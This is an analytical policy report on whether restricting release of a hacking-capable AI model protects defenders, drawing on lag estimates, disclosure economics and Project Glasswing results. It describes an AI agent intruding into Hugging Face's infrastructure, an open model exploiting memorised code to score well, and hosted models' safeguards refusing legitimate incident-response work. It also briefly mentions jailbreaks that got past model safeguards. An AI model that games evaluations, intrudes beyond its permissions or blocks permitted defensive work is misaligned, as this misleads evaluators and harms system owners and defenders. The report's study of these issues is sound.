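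Memorisation can also inflate a model's score. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this need not distort their comparison with open models, but it weakens any claim about how well either kind would do on unfamiliar code. CAISI's software tests suggest how much familiarity may matter. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90% on a well-known public benchmark, but they scored 42% and 80% on one that CAISI keeps private.

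Old benchmarks can also understate the gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era and that comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake. Once the leaders approach the maximum score, followers can catch up on the benchmark while the leaders keep improving in ways it doesn't measure.

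The harness, or software around a model, can matter more than the choice of model. In the Semgrep test where GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Anthropic's coding tool, both scored below 40%. Models did better in Semgrep's own harness, which pointed them to the relevant parts of the code. With that harness, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53%. Drew Dennison of Semgrep told SC Media that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once.

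The budget for each attempt has a similar effect. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With ten million tokens, it succeeded half the time on tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that the length of task models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the fivefold budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, longer than any lag in the table. A follower with money to spend on each attempt may therefore do better than the leader did on a small budget.

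Evaluators' choices about tuning and safeguards also affect the results. AISI did not adapt the open models to its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured their capabilities, so the lag it reports is how far open models trail what an approved user might have. Most attackers have only the public version, with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. An open model that is months behind may therefore be the most capable one available to someone without approved access.

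Early in 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower could (2^(6/4.7)). If the leader could manage tasks that take an expert 12 hours, the follower could manage tasks of about five hours. Later models exceeded that trend, so the factor may now be larger.

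### Training a comparable model

Withholding a model can slow only some of the routes by which rivals catch up. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a model on another model's answers), access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding per month, the combined chance is roughly their sum. Suppose a rival would need an average of 12 months by its own training, 12 by distillation and 60 by theft. The combined rate is then 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/60 = 11/60 per month, which gives an average wait of about 5.5 months.

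Blocking theft would lengthen this wait only to six months, because theft was unlikely to begin with. Blocking distillation would lengthen it to ten months, and blocking both would lengthen it to twelve. The leader could not extend it further by guarding its own model. The numbers are invented, and real rivals combine routes, for example by distilling from one model while they train another. But the example shows why even perfect secrecy about a model gives only limited protection if others can build their own.

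Independent training becomes cheaper over time as hardware improves and researchers find more efficient algorithms. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the original GPT-4, which scores 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many to train DeepSeek-V3.2, which was released in December 2025 and scores 146.5.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders will therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and developers with smaller budgets will be able to afford the same capabilities later.

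If everyone had the same algorithms and equipment, a rival's lag would depend on its budget:

Lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ rival's budget) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 in under six months, sooner than the difference in computation would suggest. If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls to a third each year, a rival with a third of the leader's budget would be one year behind, and a rival with a tenth would be about two years behind. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI used 11 times as much computation for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, which would put Moonshot more than two years behind.

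The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the index has wide margins of error, but these uncertainties are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Moonshot probably used more efficient methods, learned from other companies' models and publications, or did both. A leader can slow this kind of catching up a little by keeping its training methods secret. Withholding the finished model doesn't slow a rival's own training, but export controls on chips might.

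### Distillation

Distillation requires access to the leading model's answers but not its weights. A rival sends the hosted model many questions, through one account or thousands, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the work of finding good training examples, particularly for long tasks where the leader's model shows each step it took. The rival still needs a capable model of its own to train.

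In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was examining whether Chinese companies had trained their models on American ones, and called the practice, known as distillation, theft of intellectual property. Experts disagree about whether the Chinese company Moonshot depends on distillation as heavily as its accusers claim, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

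A company that keeps a model entirely in-house prevents outsiders from copying its answers. Restricted release leaves some copying possible, because a vetted customer could pass on what the model produced, though not nearly as much as thousands of public accounts could collect. If the public can use the model but classifiers block its exploits, rivals can still learn from its other work, such as ordinary programming, which may also help with hacking.

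The case of GLM-5.3 leaves unclear how much this matters. Z.ai had no normal access to Mythos Preview, yet its model came close to it on ExploitBench within about four months, which suggests that Z.ai did not need that access. But by then Anthropic had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same tier with strict limits on hacking. Other companies' models were also available, so withholding Mythos Preview did not prevent rivals from distilling the next best model.

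### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities without having to train it. The lag then lasts only until the theft, however far behind the thief's own models were. The thief can also run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and retrain it not to refuse requests.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risk that its weights will be stolen, because the file still exists. It may reduce the risk slightly if fewer computers and employees handle the model. It may also make the file more attractive to steal, since nobody can get the same capability by buying a subscription, and thieves can learn where to look from an announcement that a secret model is unusually good at hacking. A hosted release does not give out the weights either, so the developer's security probably matters more here than the choice between withholding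 and hosting.

### Better software around weaker models

Rivals can also improve the harness without changing the model. A company can divide an attack among several copies of a model, have one copy check another's work, or give each copy better tools. It can also combine models from different developers. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, a system that does this and switches to another model if a government restricts one of them. Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra matches Mythos Preview on engineering and science benchmarks. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology has announced a system of several cooperating AI agents, which its founder called "China's version of Mythos", according to SC Media.

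These are the companies' own descriptions. Semgrep's results are better evidence that the approach works, at least for finding one type of flaw. Withholding a stronger model doesn't block this approach, because rivals only need models that are already available. They also benefit from every improvement in those models without training anything.

### From download to use

Even when an open-weight model matches a withheld one, people need the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026, needs at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the calculation in AI), more than people have at home. Commey therefore treats the release of the weights and the start of effective use as separate events, with a delay that can vary by group.

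Renting shortens this delay. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers, in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. That is too much for most curious teenagers but not for a criminal group that expects a large ransom. Setting up the machines also takes skill, and the company that owns them could notice what its customer is doing.

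Most people who want to use such a model will not rent a whole cluster, because they can pay a company that already runs the model and share the cost of the hardware with its other customers. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it tested. A company that hosts the model can monitor and refuse requests, much as the developer of a closed model can. But once the weights are public, anyone can host the model, so a customer refused by one company can try another.

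Smaller models need even less hardware. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices.

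## When does a delay protect anyone?

A delay of a few months has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. In the hospital example, where vetting cuts attacks from 15 a year to one, a six-month delay would prevent about seven attacks, after which they would return to the full rate. If hospitals spent the six months on repairs that stop half of the attacks, they would also avoid seven or eight a year afterward. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what people do with the time.

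### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. In her version, it begins when people can clearly forecast the capability, possibly before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

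Toner thinks preparation is more realistic than keeping a capability scarce forever, because catching up keeps getting cheaper. A government can keep track of the few organisations that can afford to train the best model. But a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can, she writes, often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

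She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping frontier models private for a while, which she supports. Evaluators can also start it sooner by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. If the first model that can build exploits appears in April and open models follow in August, hospitals that first hear of the problem in April have four months to prepare. A warning from testers in January would give them seven months without requiring anyone to give up access to a model.

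Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what such preparation might consist of. Like Anderljung and Hazell, they treat harm as the end of a chain of events. Withholding a model slows an early link, the spread of the capability. Adaptation takes the spread as given and reduces what follows from it, in one of three ways:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly. For example, governments can agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders.
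- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed. A hospital can find and patch the flaws in its software.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The hospital can keep backup power and practise restoring its systems.

Much of this preparation requires no access to the withheld model. A hospital can install a generator without using any AI, as long as someone has told it why it might need one. A developer that keeps a model private can therefore still help people who don't have access by describing what the model can do.

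Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to identify risks, choose responses and carry them out. But they note that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after people widely understood the harm, so a few months may not achieve much. Toner has similar doubts. She thinks critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the protection from a delay without any new release. Neither Toner nor Bernardi and colleagues estimate how much harm a given delay prevents, but an older problem in software security can help with that question.

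### The precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the company that makes the program (the vendor) and wait for a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long the wait should be. In its model, a social planner sets a protected period before the flaw becomes public, and the vendor decides when to release its patch.

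Without pressure, the vendor usually releases the patch later than would be best for society, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. The planner can make the vendor hurry by shortening the protected period, since customers will blame the vendor if the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready. But with no protected period, attackers would learn of the flaw before anyone could fix it. The best deadline therefore lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. In practice, 90 days with a possible extension of 30 became the industry norm, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

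Arora and colleagues also find that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch. The planner can set a shorter deadline if some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature. But workarounds can increase the total harm to society, because users who have one make things worse for those who do not. For example, a large hospital group might switch off the feature the same afternoon, while a village clinic might not know how.

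Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for this system to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to develop an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet. Many people can now easily find the same flaw independently, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

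The case for secrecy also weakens when flaws become easier to find. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a hacker, and users who must decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. In the model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only if hackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. When searching is hard, disclosure may give hackers a flaw they would not have found, but when it is easy, they are likely to attack anyway and the warning at least helps users.

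A developer that withholds a flaw-finding model has less control over the delay than someone who keeps quiet about a flaw. A flaw stays secret until somebody else happens to find it, whereas several well-funded companies are trying to match the model. A patch also closes one flaw permanently, but the model will keep finding others, including in programs not yet written. The lesson about deadlines may still apply, because defenders who expect to have a model to themselves indefinitely have less reason to hurry than those who know when everyone else will get it.

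### Who has to wait

A delay can also hold back defenders. Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often with little money. A criminal group can buy stolen access to a restricted model, but a hospital can't legally do the same.

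Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate while the model is restricted. To compare the two groups, he adds up the time each can expect to have the capability and gives less weight to access in the distant future:

Discounted access = a ÷ (r × (a + r))

Here a is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and r is the discount rate, both per year. A group that gets the capability after T years and keeps it permanently has discounted access of e^(−rT)/r. If a is constant, the average of e^(−rT) is a/(a + r), which gives the formula.

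In Commey's baseline case, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait an average of about 12.6 and 17 months. With a discount rate of 0.35 a year, attackers have about 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders have 1.90. Publishing the weights immediately would give both groups 2.86 (1 ÷ 0.35). Restriction therefore reduces attackers' discounted access by 0.77 years and defenders' by 0.95. It delays defenders more than attackers whenever attackers find substitutes at a faster rate.

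Because these are averages, the defenders can still get there first. With the baseline rates, they would do so 42% of the time.

A government may care more about where each side stands on a particular date. After one year of restriction, the chance of having found a substitute is 61% for the attackers and about 50% for the defenders. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and about 50 for the defenders.

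Different rates can reverse this result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The model may also be more useful to one group than the other. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much out of the model, so release adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders'.

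All these rates are illustrative. The measured lag of four to seven months for open-weight models can't replace them, because it is based on when models are published, not on when a criminal gang can use them or a clinic has protection. Commey points out that nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute, or how long different kinds of defenders need.

### Deploying a fix in time

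Commey also calculates how likely a defender-first window is to work, meaning that the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before the window closes and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute:

Chance of deploying in time = m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy, s is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders would finish deploying before attackers found a substitute if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of these happens before the window closes.

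Suppose that defenders need 4.8 months on average (m = 2.5), attackers need six (s = 2) and the window lasts half a year. Defenders then have about a 50% chance of deploying in time. A longer window hardly helps, because the chance cannot rise above 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or 56%. Faster deployment helps much more, as the formula shows when attackers need six months on average:

| Defenders' average time to deploy | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No end date |
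|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 months | 21% | 31% | 37% | 38% |
| 4.8 months | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 2.4 months | 59% | 69% | 71% | 71% |

Defenders who need 2.4 months have a better chance with a three-month window than defenders who need 4.8 months do with unlimited time. A developer that wants to protect people may therefore do more good by paying for engineers to test and install patches than by holding the model back for another six months.

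Constant rates allow either side to finish implausibly early, as they do with the rivals' release dates. If attackers could not get a substitute before the end of the sixth month, defenders who average 4.8 months would have a 71% chance of finishing by then. If attackers kept their constant rate but defenders always took exactly 4.8 months, the defenders' chance of finishing first would fall to 45%.

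The formula describes a single representative deployment. For a thousand hospitals with the same deployment rate, a 50% chance means 500 would be protected in time on average. Commey also leaves out patches that fail and the possibility that a chosen defender leaks the model, so the true chance of protection in time could be lower.

### When open release beats control

Commey also works out when publishing a model's weights would do less harm than controlling access to them. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to sophisticated attackers' access and falls in proportion to defenders' access. The faster these attackers find substitutes, the less harm controlling access prevents, so there may be a rate above which open release does less harm.

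To find this threshold, first suppose that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Let x be the amount by which open release would then be worse than control, as a share of all the harm these attackers could do if they had the model from the start. The threshold is

Substitution rate at which release overtakes control = r × x ÷ (1 − x)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and an x of 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, so open release is better if attackers need less than about nine months on average to find a substitute. If x is 0.9, open release is better only if they need less than four months. However quickly they find substitutes, control is better if x is one or more, and open release is better if x is zero or less.

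Casual attackers can raise x above one. They rarely steal weights or train their own models, so open release gives them an ability they would otherwise lack. In Commey's baseline, controlled access reduces their misuse by 96% compared with unguarded open weights. Removable safeguards on open weights reduce it by 62%, since some people won't bother to remove them. If there are many casual attackers, controlled access can be the best policy even though it delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers.

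Commey assumes that casual misuse stays at the same low level indefinitely under controlled access. But as with vetting in the earlier example, restriction would prevent much less casual misuse once a rival published a comparable model that was cheap and easy to use.

Restricting a model takes nothing away from a hostile state that already has a comparable one, Commey notes, though it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction then makes sense only if the combined benefit of preventing casual misuse and avoiding the risk of publishing weights that nobody can recall outweighs what defenders lose.

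With all values at baseline, the defender-first window ranks narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then open weights with minimal restrictions. The best window is 1.72 years, but Commey allowed windows of at most two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey spread the combinations evenly across ranges chosen for illustration, and nobody knows how likely each one is in reality, so 18.3% is not the probability that controlled access is the right policy. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges and rose to 32.3% when he widened them.

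### The same model for both sides

Commey treats deployment as a single step, while Landolt and colleagues divide it into several in a game with three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory decides how many weeks only the defender will have its new model, while the attacker has to use the previous one. The defender and the attacker then race for 48 weeks over a small number of flaws.

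The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users still need time to install. Landolt and colleagues assume that a ninth of users install the patch each week, based on an industry figure of about 63 days for repairs. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

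Each step has a certain chance of success per week, depending on which AI model the player has. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week, so this step takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 weeks on average. Adding up the steps in this way gives a rough idea of who finishes first. These times leave out the installation of the patch and attacks that work backwards from it:

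| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.6 lengthens the attacker's lead from a week and a half to about three weeks. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the defender finishes a week and a half ahead.

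The full game gives a similar result. When both sides always have the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's overall result improves only very slightly. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the frequency falls to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers but gain little when both sides improve together. They attribute this to the defender's longer path. But with GPT-4o, the defender ships the patch before the attacker has an exploit, even though the path is just as long, so part of the result must come from the newer models' particular abilities. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of building an exploit rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%. A model that improved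 patching more than attacking might help defenders even if everyone got it on the same day.

For Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice in the game is a window of 24 weeks. Attack frequency is then 0.27, almost as low as when the attacker never gets the model. A longer window would add little protection and increase the laboratory's cost of waiting. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost and chose a value themselves, so the 24-week figure is not a precise recommendation. In a version of the game with one flaw instead of two, the typical best window is only 12 weeks.

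The weekly chances are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances as each expert after seeing benchmark results. They then varied the estimates at random within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement. For Mythos Preview, a defender-first window remained the best choice in 95% of the trials. But five characters played by one language model are likely to share its errors, so their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

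Some of the other simplifications favour the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, while others favour the attacker, who loses nothing by attacking. For a laboratory with close competitors, the most important omission is that the game has no competing laboratories, which Landolt and colleagues leave to future work. The attacker gets a better model only when the laboratory decides to release it.

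The best window in a world without competitors, 168 days, is about as long as the measured lag of open-weight models. A window that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have run until late September, but GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview on one test, was already out in August. Competitors may therefore catch up around the time the window ends, or somewhat earlier, which leaves almost no room for a slow start.

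Landolt and colleagues also found that, of the abilities they tested in the game, the defender's skill at testing and writing patches had the largest effect on the success of attacks. If users installed a patch within about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain nothing by working backwards from it. These results agree with Commey's formula, in which speeding up the defenders can be worth more than lengthening the delay.

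### Defenders whom safeguards stopped

Both models assume that the chosen defenders can use the AI they receive. In July 2026, a security team was unable to do so. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the team wanted to reconstruct what the agent had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026; published 16 July, according to The Stack) describes how the team first tried to do its analysis with frontier models hosted by other companies. This required sending large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The team then finished the analysis by running Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers,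 which also avoided sending the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, to another company.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's team had tried a model from a leading American company, which it did not name. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own computers before an incident.

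The attacker had no such trouble. OpenAI later found that the main cause of the intrusion was one of its internal research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. As Commey points out, this does not show that ordinary hosted access led to the attack or that publishing the model's weights would have prevented it.

The episode shows that safeguards can delay a defender when hours matter, but not how often they do. Hugging Face reported no comparison of similar teams working with and without safeguards, and it is not known how quickly a provider could have lifted the block if asked. The team had an alternative only because Z.ai had published a capable model the month before. Open releases by rivals shorten the delay for attackers, but this one also helped the defenders.

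Commey suggests two ways to help such teams without giving everyone the same access. A provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has checked. Their access would be limited to a particular case, logged in records that nobody can secretly alter, and reviewed afterwards. Alternatively, a hospital or power company could keep a vetted model on its own computers, and the model would not have to be publicly downloadable. The emergency mode keeps the weights with the provider, but the victim must send the provider sensitive data. A local copy lets the victim keep that data in-house but adds another place from which someone could steal the weights.

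### Conditions for an adequate restricted release

These models and cases suggest five conditions under which a restricted release is likely to protect people.

1. A fix exists. Defenders need something useful to do with the extra time. For a flaw in a widely used program, this is usually a patch. If a hospital scanner is so old that nobody maintains its software, the hospital might have to disconnect it from the network or replace it. If defenders have no such option, a delay postpones the harm but leaves them no safer when it ends.

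2. The recipients cover the exposed systems. It isn't enough to give the model to a few large software companies if hospitals also depend on code that two volunteers maintain in their spare time. Commey argues that additional maintainers protect programs and places that more copies of one company's work would not reach. The recipients must also be able to use the model for real defensive work, which the Hugging Face team could not do with the hosted models it tried.

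3. They deploy before substitutes arrive. A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed it. The developer therefore has to compare the time from first access to installation with the time attackers need to find another adequate model. It should do this separately for each task, because attackers may have a substitute for finding flaws long before they have one for building exploits.

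4. The weights stay secure. This pulls against the need for wide coverage. If 50 recipients each held a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Hosted access avoids this particular risk, although someone could still misuse the recipients' accounts.

5. Widening depends on milestones. Commey proposes tying wider access to results such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the patches alone. A date on the calendar shows only that time has passed.

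Partly meeting several conditions can provide little protection. Suppose a fix exists for 90% of the flaws a model can find, the recipients cover 80% of the exposed systems, and each recipient has a 50% chance of deploying in time. If these are independent, recipients will repair only about 36% of the flaws across all the systems before attackers can exploit them. Attackers can concentrate on the remaining 64%. Doubling the window might raise the 50% only to 55%, as in the earlier example, and the total to 40%. Extending coverage to every exposed system instead would raise the total to 45%.

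If access widens only when the recipients have met their milestones, slow recipients can keep everyone else waiting, much as a vendor without a disclosure deadline can put off its patch. A developer could combine milestones with a target date, publish progress towards the milestones and require itself to explain any extension.

It also needs a plan for a rival that releases a comparable model before the milestones are met. Commey's reasons to review a release decision include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, the removal of safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised fixes. If attackers already have an adequate substitute, continued restriction may mainly deny the model to hospitals that were not among the first recipients. The developer would then have reason to widen access for defenders at once, even if it still withheld the model from the general public.

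## What happened when Claude Mythos was held back in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had not trained for hacking. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) traces the model's hacking skill to better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work unsupervised.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

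Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven other organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and many had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, though Anthropic did not name them. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

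Participants received Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. They used it through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, without needing a copy of the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

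Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This is a loose safe-deployment condition, because Anthropic did not say what test the safeguards had to pass and would itself decide whether they had passed.

OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month. The company released more cyber models in June and August, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

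On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website about the models, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards in some areas.

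On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak (a way past Fable 5's safeguards), according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The government then issued its order against foreign users, and Anthropic took both models offline. One jailbreak doesn't show how much misuse the safeguards would have allowed, but a published test standard would have let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met its own condition on 9 June.

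Anthropic kept widening access for defenders. On 6 October it opened three access tiers that security professionals could apply for, covering newer models such as Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

The early partners found flaws much faster than before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

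Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could move quickly because it owns the code, employs people to repair it and delivers updates automatically.

Open-source software was a harder case. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the same rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

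Before telling maintainers about a flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduced it, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report, unless the maintainers had asked to receive findings unchecked. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's running total for the same day: 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, with patches for 97 of the flaws.

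Garrity (2026) repeated the count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was nearly five months old. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He took his figures from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw, and compared them with the totals on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
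|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

Maintainers had therefore patched between 8% and 17% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and less than 2% of those the model had flagged. The second figure understates their progress, because some of the flagged flaws were false alarms or trivial. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger. Among the flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

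Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched.

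After nearly five months, about 90% of the model's findings had still not reached a maintainer. The defender-first window had hardly begun for those flaws, because the volunteers who would fix them had not been told about them. The delay also wasted some of the work, as Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

The $100 million in credits paid for running the model, while the $4 million in donations went to organisations that support the people who fix flaws. Those sums reflect an expectation that finding flaws would be the hard part, but by May Anthropic had concluded that checking, reporting and patching them was the bottleneck.

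Companies that repaired their own code made more progress, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that staff who can change the code may matter more to a defender than the strongest model, at least for ordinary flaws.

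### A comparison with firms that had no access

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tested whether Mythos Preview helped the Glasswing companies. He compared 13 of them with Chinese technology firms such as Huawei and Lenovo, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. If both groups had benefited only from better public AI tools, their published vulnerabilities should have risen by similar amounts.

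The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, a much better result than for open-source projects.

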